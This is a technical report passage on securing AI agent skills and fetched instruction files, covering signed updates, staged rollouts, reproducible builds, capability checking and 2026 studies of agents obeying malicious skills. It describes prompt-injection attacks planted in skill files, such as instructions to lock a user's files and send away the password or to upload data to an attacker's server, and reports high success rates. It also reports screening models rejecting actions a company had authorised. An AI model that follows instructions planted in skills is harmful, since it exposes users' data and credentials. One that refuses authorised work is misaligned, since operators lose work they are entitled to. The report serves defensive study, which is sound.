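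Linux distributions rely on mirrors, servers that outside organizations run to share the load. For *A Look In the Mirror*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) invented a hosting company, applied to run official mirrors for five distributions, and concluded that getting control of one was trivial. They found that an attacker with a mirror could compromise users of all ten package managers they studied without stealing a signing key. Some package managers didn't check signatures, and others checked them but still accepted outdated packages with known security holes. In a draft of the study, they estimated that an attacker could compromise between 150 and 1,500 computers a week with a mirror costing $50 a week.

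A stolen key is even more dangerous, because the attacker can sign new files. In August 2008 an attacker broke into one of Red Hat's package-signing systems and signed several malicious versions of the remote-login program OpenSSH. Red Hat believed that the key itself had stayed safe in special hardware. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) points out that this made little difference to customers, because Red Hat had no secure way to tell their machines to reject those packages.

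### How The Update Framework divides trust

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to keep an update system working safely after an attacker has stolen some of its keys. TUF divides the authority of a single signing key among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file:

| Role | What its file contains | Where its keys are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The keys for all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, for rare use |
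| Targets | The size and hash of every file that clients may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, or on an automated system |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | Online, on an automated system |

The Update Framework's specification places no limits on what the installed files contain, and it mentions single text files as one possibility. A heartbeat file would therefore qualify. When an agent's software looks for a new version, it goes through these steps:

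1. The software comes with a trusted copy of the root file. It looks for newer root files and replaces its copy if they pass the checks.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date.
3. If there is a new snapshot file, it downloads that file, compares the hash with the one in the timestamp file, and repeats the other checks.
4. It does the same for the targets file, whose version number must match the snapshot.
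5. It downloads the instruction file, up to the listed size, and compares the hash. Only then does the agent get to read the file.

The software protects existing installations from rollback by rejecting any version number lower than one it has already accepted. A newly installed agent has no earlier version to compare against, but an old timestamp file has usually expired, which partly protects it. The snapshot stops mix-and-match attacks by specifying which targets files belong together.

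Expiry dates also expose freeze attacks, in which an attacker keeps serving the same timestamp file, because the attacker can't extend the file's expiry date without the timestamp key. However, under the specification, if the file has the same version number as the stored copy, the client stops without an error before it checks the expiry date. A client that follows these steps literally could miss a freeze, so clients should check the expiry date of their stored copy at every poll.

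Expiry means someone has to keep signing new timestamp files even when nothing else has changed. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says it addresses a fairly narrow threat. That objection is fair for software that changes twice a year, but weaker for instructions that agents fetch six times a day, because the operator already needs a server that runs constantly and an attacker gains a lot by keeping a dangerous instruction in use.

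### What a thief can do with each key

Each role can require several signatures. With a two-of-three threshold, three people each hold a key and any two of them must sign. A thief with one key can't sign for the role, and the project can still publish if one person loses a key.

To deliver a malicious file, an attacker needs enough targets keys, the snapshot and timestamp keys, and the ability to answer clients' requests. Samuel and colleagues warn against counting the snapshot and timestamp keys as major obstacles, because projects often keep them on automated systems that are easier to break into, so the main protection is the number of targets keys required. Someone who steals only the timestamp key can extend a freeze until one of the other files expires, but can't change what clients install.

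The root role can replace any stolen key by signing a new root file. Clients accept the file only if it has enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. For example, if version 1 needs two signatures and version 2 needs three, version 2 must carry at least two from the old set and three from the new. An agent that has been off for a year can catch up on several key changes by downloading every root file it missed and checking each against the one before it.

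Someone who steals the timestamp or snapshot keys may also try to make recovery difficult by publishing files with very high version numbers. The real publisher's next release would then look like a rollback, and clients would reject it. To prevent this, TUF clients delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces either key.

If an attacker steals enough root keys, TUF provides no secure way to recover. The attacker can name new keys for every role, so the publisher has to reach users outside TUF. The specification advises publishers to assume that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

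### A design for 150,000 agents

Suppose a site like Moltbook has 150,000 agents that each fetch an instruction file every four hours, with the fetches spread evenly over time. If the site has no safeguards, an attacker who takes over its server can replace the file and reach about 625 agents a minute. The replacement would reach 18,750 agents in the first half hour and all 150,000 within four hours.

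There is no public sign that any agent product delivers instructions through TUF or a similar system, so the following design is hypothetical.

In this design, three editors hold the targets keys on separate machines, and any two must sign a new instruction file. An automated system signs a new timestamp file every hour. Timestamp files expire after 24 hours, and snapshot files expire after a week. A different group keeps the three root keys offline, and signing with them also takes two of the three.

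An attacker who takes over only the web server can no longer change the agents' instructions. They can still replay the latest timestamp file until it expires, but each agent detects the expiry at its next poll, so a freeze can last at most about 28 hours. Hourly signing also gives the operator most of a day to repair a broken signing system before agents start to report a problem. The extra traffic is small because the agents make only about ten polls a second in total, or 900,000 a day, and most polls need only the timestamp file.

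The benefit of two-of-three signing depends on how separate the keys are. If each key had a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least two being stolen that year would be 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. But if all three editors used the same password manager or infected signing program, one break-in could expose every key. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together offer no more security than one key, and they recommend generating keys with different software.

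Two honest editors can also sign a malicious file, because an attacker who controls their shared drafts folder might add a sentence after they finish reading and before they sign. Each editor should therefore use their own machine to compute the hash of the text they read, and sign only that hash. This closes a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, but it won't help if both editors read carelessly.

### Releasing to 1 percent first

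A staged release limits how many agents receive a bad file before anyone notices. In this design, 1 percent of the agents (1,500) adopt a new version without a waiting period, another 9 percent wait 24 hours, and the rest wait 48 hours. A malicious file would reach those 1,500 agents at about six a minute over the first four hours. If the operator withdrew it within the first day, the other 99 percent would never follow it.

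Each agent's software has to enforce the stages of a rollout. If the server decided who received a new file, anyone who took over the server could send it to every agent at once. Putting the rollout percentages in the signed targets file, which TUF allows, would prevent that, but an attacker with two editors' keys could sign a file that set the percentage to 100. The software should instead use a secret random number to assign itself to a group, and measure the delay from when it first sees the new version.

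The groups should also stay the same for some time. If each agent drew a new group for every version, an attacker who kept publishing new versions would get another 1 percent chance of reaching each agent at every poll. Over six polls in a day, this would reach about 8,800 agents. Drawing the groups once a month would keep the first stage at 1,500 agents, though the same users would then bear the risk of receiving updates first all month.

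A small first group can reveal a common fault. If a bad instruction caused a visible problem on one machine in 500, a first group of 1,500 agents would have about a 95 percent chance of showing it at least once. Theft is harder to detect, because an agent that has sent away its user's passwords may seem to be working normally. The operator should include test agents with fake passwords in the first group and watch for anyone using those passwords. These checks would still miss an instruction that took effect only after a week.

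*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar delay for container images, the packaged programs that companies run on servers. The system records each signature in Sigstore's public log, and a monitor checks the log for signatures that nobody can explain. If the monitor runs once an hour, a thief's signature may go unnoticed for an hour, so an acceptance delay helps only if it is long enough to cover that hour and the time needed to respond. In the paper's trial, entries took about 12 minutes to appear in the log, so a 24-hour first stage would leave plenty of time to respond if someone were on duty.

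The stages also slow down legitimate corrections, because a new version takes about 52 hours instead of four to reach every agent. An exception for urgent versions would be as open to abuse here as in a waiting period. A safer exception would let the operator only stop the current instructions or return agents to the previous version, which they have already used. Since this can't introduce new text, one editor's signature could be enough. Someone who stole a single key could then only pause the heartbeat or bring back a recent mistake.

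Several compromises would still succeed to some extent:

| What the attacker controls | Result without safeguards | Result with this design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The web server | All agents within four hours | A freeze of up to about 28 hours |
| The server and the timestamp key | All agents within four hours | A freeze of up to about a week |
| The server and one editor's key | All agents within four hours | No new instructions, but a possible pause or a return to the previous version |
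| The server, two editors' keys, and the snapshot and timestamp keys | All agents within four hours | 1,500 agents on the first day, 15,000 on the second, then all |
| The server and two root keys | All agents within four hours | The same reach, with no secure recovery through TUF |
| A draft that two editors sign without noticing the change | All agents within four hours | 1,500 agents on the first day |

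If an attacker controls the server and enough keys, a staged rollout only gives the operator more time to respond. The operator can sign a new root file that revokes the stolen keys, but the attacker can refuse to deliver it. The operator therefore has to regain control of the server or warn users by another route before the later groups adopt the attacker's file. Prompt injections in the site's posts remain a separate risk.

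### Fetching data and keeping the instructions local

Many heartbeats don't need remote instructions. The guide for MegaPlan, a site where agents contribute evidence on open problems, tells agents never to fetch and follow them. Instead, an agent checks whether the service is running, reads the lists of problems and published plans, compares them with a record it keeps on its own machine, and decides locally whether to contribute.

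In the guide's example, the local record holds the time of the last poll, the number of findings on a problem and a score for how much the contributors agree. An ordinary program could poll the server and check these values without a model, and start the agent only when a number changed. A server that can send only a number between 0 and 1 can't send an agent instructions to upload its user's files. It could report false numbers and cause every agent to start at once, but the agents would still do only what their local instructions allow.

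This protection disappears once the data includes free text. MegaPlan's agents must read a problem before they can contribute, and the person who wrote it may have included an instruction. The guide tells agents to treat remote content as untrusted, but a model may fail to follow that rule. The agent's software can reduce the danger by accepting only listed fields, limiting their length and type, and opening free text in a session that can't run commands or use private accounts.

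Data-only fetching suits most scheduled tasks better than the TUF design because it needs no signing keys and a single developer can set it up. The local instructions change only when the user installs an update, which can go through the usual review. A signed remote file is worth the extra work when an operator has to change what agents do within a day or two and has several people who can hold keys. A marketplace could run such a system for small authors. In a prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of about 8,000 Python libraries its own signing role, so that developers could sign only their own libraries.

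### Showing changes without wearing users out

A user can read a change to an instruction more easily than a change to code. The update screen could show the old and new sentences side by side. It should display the raw text, including any hidden comments, and compare it with the version the user last approved, which may not be the last one the agent downloaded.

But someone with 20 skills that each change twice a month would get 40 approval requests a month, nearly all for harmless edits. At that rate, approval fatigue (accepting requests unread) is likely. Developers who use package managers also respond to false alarms by adding exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's policy against releases with weaker evidence. In 994 of them (22 percent), the developers had added an exception for the same legitimate release of the semver package. An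 exception for one exact version is fairly safe, but the setting also lets developers exempt a whole package, which would let a later malicious release through.

The agent's software could ask the user only about changes that give a skill more power, such as a new web address, command, tool or recipient for the user's data, and list other changes in a weekly summary. A program can find most of these additions without interpreting the text. It would miss a request in ordinary words, such as an instruction to include the user's settings in every report, so someone still has to read the full text. In a company, one reviewer can do this for everyone. For the 150,000 agents in the example, the two editors are better placed to do it than the users.

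### What an agent should do when verification fails

When a check fails, TUF's client discards the new file, stops the update and reports the reason. Under the specification, the software that uses TUF decides what to do next, but the client must be able to try again later.

The software around the model should handle the failure and keep the rejected file away from the model. An agent that can't complete a step often looks for another way, so the software should also prevent it from fetching the same file directly from the website. The software should write its own error message instead of passing on the server's response, since an attacker could put instructions in an error page.

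The right response to a failed update depends on the cause. If the network is down, the agent can keep using its last verified instructions until they expire. If a signature or hash is wrong, or the version is too old, the software should keep the existing file and alert the user and the operator. Once the timestamp file expires, the software should pause the scheduled task but let the user's other work continue. It should never offer a button to accept the unverified file, because an attacker could cause the failure and wait for impatient users to press it.

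Pausing when the timestamp file expires lets an attacker switch off the heartbeat by blocking the server for a day. Missing a day of posts on a social network does little harm. But if the scheduled task monitored a hospital's equipment, stopping it could be more dangerous than following an old instruction, so the operator might let the last verified version run for longer. Expiry also depends on the computer's clock, and Samuel and colleagues note that an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired file look current.

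### Recalling installed copies

Removing a skill from a marketplace leaves installed copies in place, and TUF doesn't change that. A publisher can stop listing a file as trusted, but this only prevents new downloads.

The agent's software therefore also needs a list of withdrawn hashes, as it does for pinned plugins. The list needs a signature and an expiry date, or an attacker could freeze it at a version that doesn't include the malicious skill. The software also has to check the list at startup, before any skill loads. Otherwise, a laptop that has been off for two weeks might run the withdrawn skill before it receives the updated list.

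Disabling a bad skill doesn't undo what it has already done. Li and colleagues point out that a skill with permission to write files can change AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which hold instructions that agents read at startup. Those changes would affect sessions that never use the skill. A recall notice should therefore list the files users should inspect and the passwords they should replace. The software should move the skill to a locked folder rather than erase it, so investigators can see what it contained.

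Fotiou and colleagues recommend similar steps for container images. The organization removes the compromised identity from its list of approved signers, blocks the malicious hashes, and isolates or rolls back any running copies. It can't erase the malicious signature from the public log, but it can add a record that it has withdrawn the image.

### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Most of the rules apply from December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is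 due within 14 days after a fix becomes available, and one on a severe incident is due within a month.

The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users and explain what they can do, so a covered company couldn't remove a compromised product without telling its users. One of the regulation's examples of a severe incident is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel for security updates. If a company's agent distributed such an update, the duty to report would be fairly clear.

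It is less clear whether the duties reach skills, which the regulation doesn't mention. It defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code", and a SKILL.md file may contain only prose. It also covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarizes the Commission's July 2026 guidance, which isn't legally binding. Under that guidance, free open-source software from individuals generally falls outside the law, and so do services that run entirely on a remote server. Free software can fall within the law if a company uses it to make money from another product.

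These definitions suggest the following answers, though no regulator or court appears to have confirmed them:

| Case | Do the reporting duties apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company's agent that customers install | Yes | It is a commercial software product |
| Instructions that the company includes in that agent | Probably | They affect the security of a covered product |
| A company's free plugin with scripts, which promotes its paid service | Probably | It contains code and supports a business |
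| A company's skill that contains only prose | Unclear | The text may not count as computer code |
| A free skill from an individual | Probably not | The individual doesn't supply it commercially |
| A marketplace that only lists other people's skills | No, for those skills | The law doesn't treat a pure intermediary as a manufacturer |
| A website whose instructions agents fetch | Probably not | It is a remote service, and users install no product |

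The law probably covers instructions that ship with an agent, even if they contain no code, because an incident also counts as severe if it can damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data. A malicious sentence in a built-in skill could do that. The law would be harder to apply to the Paperclip skills and a hijacked heartbeat, because the skills came from an anonymous publisher and the heartbeat would come from a website.

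The reporting duties also depend on an actual attack or incident. Plugin4Shell was a flaw in products that the law probably covers, but researchers found it and no known attack used it. The regulation exempts vulnerabilities found in good-faith research from mandatory reporting, so Anthropic could have fixed the flaw without reporting it even if the duties had applied in June.

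## Can reproducible builds be applied to instructions written in plain language?

A secure update system delivers exactly what its signers approved, even if an attacker has already altered the program on the build server, as at SolarWinds. Reproducible builds let outsiders detect this tampering by rebuilding the program and comparing the results. This check is trivial for a skill because its text doesn't need to be built. It is much harder to check what an agent will do with the text, because the same instructions can lead to different actions.

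### How independent rebuilds expose tampering

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies of the program, as Levsen explains in *reproduce.debian.net* (2026). He describes how volunteers check packages for the Linux distribution Debian:

1. When Debian builds a package, it saves a record of the build environment.
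2. An independent machine uses the record to recreate that environment, then builds the package again from source.
3. The machine compares its result with the package that Debian distributes.

An attacker who tampers with Debian's build server would have to tamper with the independent machines in the same way to avoid a mismatch. But mismatches usually come from timestamps and folder names that end up in the finished package. Developers have to remove these because a backdoor could otherwise go unnoticed among the harmless differences.

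The shares below come from Levsen's May 2026 slides and from papers summarized in July by Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work.

| Software | Share of rebuilds that were identical | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PCs | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's current release, for ordinary PCs | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Security updates to the current release | 82.7% | Levsen |
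| Android apps from F-Droid that had reproduced before and could still be built | 94% | Reproducible Builds |
| Popular Python packages from PyPI, with two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% | Reproducible Builds |

Debian now enforces reproducible builds. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* on 10 May that new packages that failed to reproduce, and packages that had stopped reproducing, could no longer enter the next release. Gevers added in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

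Users benefit most if their software checks for a matching rebuild before it installs anything. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration of this. A tool called repro-threshold intercepts each Debian download and asks two independent rebuilders for signed statements that they produced the same package. Installation fails if the package or any of its dependencies lacks them. Under this strict rule, if each package had a 97.2 percent chance of reproducing, independently of the others, a program that needed 20 packages would have only a 57 percent chance of installing.

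Rebuilding also can't reveal a backdoor in the source files, such as the one in XZ Utils. Muto and Suzaki, in a paper that Reproducible Builds summarizes, point out that a rebuild can repeat a compromise in the build tools without detecting it. They propose recording which files the build opened so that outsiders can look for unexpected ones.

### Which parts of a skill need rebuilding

A user can check whether a marketplace altered the PDF skill's instructions by hashing the installed SKILL.md file and comparing the result with the hash of the copy in the developer's repository.

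Compiled programs in a skill's folder, like those in the TrojanPony skills, need the full check. A marketplace could require authors to supply the source code and a record of the build environment, and the marketplace could then build the program from them.

Whether generated text can be reproduced depends on what generated it. If an ordinary program fills in SKILL.md from a product's documentation, anyone with the same documentation can run the program again. If a language model wrote the file, a second request would probably give different wording, so the author should treat the model's text as source, store it in the repository and have someone review it.

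The packages a skill installs are the largest gap, because so few Python packages rebuild identically. The study behind the PyPI figures, which covered 12,180 popular releases, also introduced a comparison tool that ignores differences it can classify as harmless. Among rebuilds from equivalent source, it matched 60.2 percent of those made with one rebuilding tool and 78.9 percent of those made with the other. Users of the comparison tool have to trust its rules about what is harmless, which they wouldn't need to do if the files were identical.

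A rebuild also has to start from the right source. In a second paper that Reproducible Builds summarizes, researchers tried to match 2,984 PyPI packages to commits in their public repositories. Version tags failed to identify the commit for 15 percent of them. Comparing file contents worked much better and reduced the commits an auditor would have to search from 10.3 million to under 65,000. This comparison could also reveal files in a release that are missing from its repository, like the one containing the trigger line in XZ.

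Old versions become harder to rebuild, which matters for users who pin a skill for years. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of F-Droid apps that had once reproduced. Of these, 83 percent still built, and about 78 percent of the total came out identical. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. A marketplace that wants to recheck old skills should keep copies of the packages those skills use.

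The DevGuard project shows how a publisher could do this for its own software. It builds each container image on GitHub's servers and again on separate government infrastructure, then compares the hashes. This comparison is stronger than provenance alone, which stayed valid when attackers took over TanStack's release process. If TanStack's builds had been reproducible, a second build without the poisoned cache would have produced different files.

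### One sentence, several actions

An agent may follow the same PDF skill, with the same hash, differently depending on which other skills are installed. Suppose the skill ends with the instruction "Save the completed form where the whole team can find it." An agent with no other skills will probably save the form in the project folder. If the user has also installed a skill for the company's chat service, the agent may post the form in a channel. With a skill for publishing web pages, it might create a public link. An attacker could publish another skill that describes a shared folder the attacker can read as "the place for team documents", and the agent may then save the form there.

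An agent's action depends on the skill's text, the model, the rest of the context, and the random choices the model makes as it writes. A hash of the skill fixes only its text. Debian's record of the build environment works because it captures nearly everything besides the source code that affects the result. An agent's software could also record the model, the context and the random choices, which might let investigators replay a harmful session. But the next user will have a different context, so investigators would learn little from even a faithful replay about how the skill will behave in that user's session.

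*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* separates a skill's scripts from the model because scripts follow the fixed rules of a programming language. An analyst can therefore work out everything a script could do, but for the model has to consider a range of possible actions with different probabilities. Bhardwaj adds that a new version of the model may interpret the same instructions differently, and cites evidence that agents take varying paths even on well-defined tasks. A skill's behavior can therefore change when a company updates its model, even if nobody has changed the skill.

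### Testing behavior before accepting an update

A marketplace can still compare how an agent behaves with the old and new versions of a skill. For the PDF skill, it could prepare a set of forms, run both versions many times in a closed environment with fake passwords, and record every file, command and network address the agent used. It would hold back the update if the new version read the fake passwords or contacted an address the old version never did.

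Actions that the agent also took with the old version are harder to judge, because their frequency varies by chance. If the agent shared a form publicly in 2 of 100 runs with the old version and 5 of 100 with the new one, the difference could easily be chance. By the usual statistical standards, reliably telling a 2 percent rate from a 5 percent rate takes nearly 600 runs of each version.

Rare harmful actions take even more test runs to detect. If an action occurs in a share *q* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs about 300 clean runs to rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a harmful action that occurs in at least 1 percent of runs, and about 30,000 to rule out one that occurs in at least 1 run in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a skill that 150,000 agents each use once a day would still cause about 15 harmful actions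 daily.

A malicious update that acts only under specific conditions is harder to catch in testing than one that acts rarely at random. Suppose the update takes effect only when the form belongs to a particular company. If none of the test forms do, no number of test runs will reveal the harmful action. The XZ backdoor was selective in a similar way.

Testers can make this harder by varying the conditions on purpose. Debian has a separate stress test that does this for builds, and Reproducible Builds lists 95.4 percent of packages in the next release as passing it on ordinary PCs. A skill marketplace could change the date, the company names in the files, the model and the other installed skills. It can't test every combination, though, because twenty other skills alone can be present or absent in more than a million ways. A company whose employees all use the same model and the same few skills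 has a much easier job, because it can test the combination it uses.

An attacker can make a condition in a compiled program very hard to find, but anyone who reads a plain-language file can see an instruction such as "if the form mentions this company, also send a copy here." To hide the condition, the attacker would have to use something vaguer, such as the sentence about the team, and rely on a second skill or a web page to give it a harmful meaning. Reading the text and testing it therefore work better together than either does alone.

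Outsiders can repeat a marketplace's tests only if they know them, but attackers who know them can write malicious updates that pass. Rebuilding software doesn't create this conflict. The marketplace could keep its current tests secret, then publish those tests and their results after replacing them.

### Comparing the meaning of two versions

Comparing meaning takes less computation because no agent has to run. But the vector method that Badhe and Tiwari tested can miss a small, dangerous edit, such as deleting the word "not" from "do not send the form outside the company".

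The method also assumes that a skill's effect depends only on its own words. If the user installs the attacker's skill for team documents, the PDF skill behaves differently, but the distance between the PDF skill's old and new text remains zero. A marketplace could improve the comparison by having a model list the actions that each version requests and flagging any additions. That would probably catch the missing "not", but it would still depend on the reviewing model interpreting the instructions the same way as the user's agent.

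### SkillFortify and declared capabilities

Bhardwaj's tool SkillFortify checks a skill against its declared permissions. It distinguishes eight kinds of resource, including files, the network, the command line and stored settings, and four levels of access (none, read, write and admin). The tool extracts web addresses, commands, code and certain keywords from the skill and works out the minimum permissions they require. For example, a web address implies at least read access to the network, and a command implies write access to the command line.

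The skill passes if its inferred access to each of the eight resources does not exceed its declared access. The PDF skill would fail if it declared only that it reads and writes files, but its instructions included a command that uploads something. Bhardwaj proves that the operations in a passing skill stay within the declared limits. This analysis is probably the closest thing to a reproducible build for a skill's instructions, because it doesn't use a language model and anyone can repeat it on the same files and get the same answer.

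The proof covers only the operations that SkillFortify extracts. It doesn't cover a command that a script assembles from fragments while running, or an address that the skill reads from another file. It also doesn't cover how a model will interpret the prose, which excludes the sentence about the team. The check needs a declaration to compare against, and the common skill format doesn't require a complete one. A malicious author could also declare full access and pass.

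SkillFortify partly addresses that last problem when it chooses which versions to install. An organization can set a list of allowed capabilities, and the tool excludes any version that needs more. If the list doesn't include network access, the tool would automatically block an update that starts to require it, whoever signed the update. In Bhardwaj's tests, SkillFortify found a compatible set of versions for 1,000 skills in a median of 27 milliseconds.

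Bhardwaj also tested how well SkillFortify finds malicious skills. He generated 540 test skills, half malicious and half harmless, and counted a skill as flagged if the tool reported a problem of medium severity or worse. SkillFortify flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the harmless ones, for an F1 score of 96.15 percent.

| Type of attack | Caught |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorized code, file tampering, added privileges, hidden data channels, remote control and cryptocurrency mining | 126 of 126 |
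| Theft of data or credentials | 74 of 78 |
| Encoded or disguised code | 25 of 26 |
| Prompt injection | 21 of 24 |
| A name close to a popular skill's | 4 of 8 |
| A public skill with the same name as a private one | 0 of 8 |

The tool caught the two naming attacks least often because detecting them requires a list of other skills' names. It also caught only 84 percent of attacks in MCP server settings, compared with 97 percent in the other two formats, because a short settings file contains less to examine.

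These results are mainly evidence about pattern matching. Simple patterns for known attacks caught all 250 skills, and a further rule that looked for encoded data combined with network access caught no more. Bhardwaj reports this and says that the formal analysis adds a guarantee rather than extra detections. The lack of false alarms doesn't follow from the proof either. He built the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious, whereas real ones often run commands and use the network. Even for skills like his, 270 clean results are consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 1.4 percent. In the large collection that Liu and colleagues studied, the rate would have to be about one-ninth of that for half of a scanner's alarms to be correct.

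### Skills that carry their own proof

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposes including proofs with each skill that are meant to show that a session contains only the kinds of action the skill declared, whether a script or the model requests them. The agent's software would recheck the proofs at startup.

The design uses static analysis to work out the most that each script could do. A checkpoint between the model and its tools rejects any request for an undeclared kind of action, and a program searches possible sequences of requests for one that breaks the rules. With ten declared capabilities and sequences of eight requests, the program has to consider 11⁸ (about 214 million) possibilities, which a computer can manage.

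This approach treats the model as an adversary that might request anything, and relies on every request passing through the checkpoint before it takes effect. Because the proof doesn't depend on predicting the model's behavior, a change of model or context can't invalidate it, which is a major advantage over behavioral tests. The proposal comes with working code, 53 automated tests and a demonstration on a sample skill. These show that the checks can run, but not how many ordinary skills would pass them or how much work skill authors would have to do.

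The proof also concerns kinds of action, and a permitted kind can still do harm. If the PDF skill is allowed to send email, it can email the form to the wrong person without exceeding its declared capabilities. With ten capabilities, a model could leak at most about 3.5 bits per request through its choice of action, according to the proposal. But the body of one permitted email could contain an entire file.

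Proving that the agent sends the form to the right person would require a precise statement of who that is. Programmers have written similarly precise specifications for a few small, critical programs. Enyedi describes seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of code with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, and notes that such work is too expensive for most software. The PDF skill is far shorter, but its phrase "where the whole team can find it" has no fixed meaning, so nothing can be proved about it. The skill's author could replace the phrase with a named folder and declare write access to that folder alone, which would give the agent's software a rule to enforce.

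## If a malicious instruction arrives, will the agent refuse it, and what limits the damage?

Some malicious instructions will get past review, pinning and signing and reach an agent. The model may recognize the harm and refuse. If it doesn't, the damage depends on what the agent's accounts, tools and network connection allow. In tests published in 2026, agents often obeyed malicious skills, so users need limits that work even when the model doesn't refuse.

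### How often agents obey malicious skills

Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Inject*, added harmful instructions to 23 legitimate skills and gave agents ordinary tasks that called for those skills. They tested 202 instruction-task pairs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, mostly with models from 2025. Some instructions were plainly destructive, such as one to lock the user's files and send the password elsewhere. Others were harmful only in some contexts. For example, one told the agent to upload a backup of every presentation to a central server, which is theft if an attacker, rather than the user's company, runs that server.

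In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) started with 471 attack commands from a public security-testing library. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 malicious skill files. Each file presented its command as a required check before any other work. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files, and approved every action in advance.

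*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight combinations of agent and model, using 879 attacks built on 71 skills. In 687, the harmful content was in the skill from the start. In the other 192, the first task looked harmless but altered the skill's files, and the harm came when a later task used the skill again.

| Test | Agent and model | What counted as success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
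| Schmotz and colleagues, plainly harmful instructions | Eight models in three agents | The agent carried out the instruction | 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) |
| Schmotz and colleagues, context-dependent instructions | Models in the same three agents | The same | 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Yang, Fu and colleagues | Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | The agent said it would run the command, or confirmed that it had | 95.5–96.1% |
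| Yang, Fu and colleagues | Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus | The same | 71.6–74.0% |
| Ning and colleagues, harmful from the start | Eight combinations | A program detected the harmful result | Up to 86.3% |
| Ning and colleagues, altered during the first task | Eight combinations | The same | Up to 69.3% |

The 96 percent for Gemini CLI is the highest figure, but it is weaker evidence of actual harm than the SkillHarm results. An attack counted as successful if the agent announced it would run the command, even if the command then failed. The request for a web app also told the agent to read every file, review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking. Yang, Fu and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a real attacker could use more elaborate methods, but the rates might be lower for users whose requests don't point the agent toward its skills.

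The context-dependent results also need careful interpretation because the agents could not know who ran the backup server. Schmotz and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a rule in the agent's standing instructions that prohibited the action. The attack's average success rate across three models fell from 46.8 to 26.1 percent. It rose to 43.7 percent when the attacker could also write one sentence of the skill's description, which the agent loads at startup. A skill's author always controls that description, so the rule would help much less against a malicious author than the drop to 26.1 percent suggests.

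Researchers have published little about how models from the second half of 2026 handle malicious skills. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) found that disguised instructions succeeded in 0 to 29.5 percent of cases with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, though the disguise makes these rates hard to compare with the earlier ones. Attacks succeeded more often in a study that didn't involve skills. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that controlled robots using GPT-6-family models. Instructions planted in what the agents read succeeded in 82 to 91 percent of trials, and no model refused anything. With GPT-6 Astra, the overall attack success rate rose from 72 percent at low reasoning effort to 94 percent at high effort, so a more capable agent may be better at completing a harmful task.

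### Why refusal is hard

Schmotz and colleagues point out that defenses designed to find instructions hidden in data don't suit skills. A harmful instruction in a skill may also look like ordinary setup. Software projects often require a developer to install a program or check some settings before starting work, so the agent has little reason to suspect a "required check". Yang, Fu and colleagues found an explicit safety refusal in only 1.99 percent of runs. More often, an attack failed because the agent overlooked the command or mentioned it without committing to run it. Ning and colleagues also found that many attacks failed because the agent never engaged with the altered file, and that the success rate was much higher when it did. A low attack success rate can therefore come from inattention, and an agent that reads its skills more thoroughly could be easier to attack.

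Agents also run scripts without reading them. In Skill-Inject, context-dependent attacks succeeded 71.8 percent of the time when the harmful step was in a separate script, compared with 53.8 percent when it was in the text of SKILL.md.

Training models to refuse more often would make them less useful. Schmotz and colleagues had language models screen skills before installation. The models approved 88 to 99 percent of the unaltered skills and rejected most of the altered ones. But many models still rejected the altered skills after the researchers added a policy that authorized the action. An agent that behaved this way would refuse to make backups that a company had authorized.

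Even a high refusal rate would leave many users exposed. Suppose models refused a malicious skill 95 percent of the time. An attack that reached 26,000 agents, the number AIR reported for its landing-page skill, would succeed on about 1,300 of them. If one user's agent loaded the skill every day for a month and each decision were independent, it would have only a 21 percent chance of refusing all 30 times.

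### How ordinary skills reach sensitive operations

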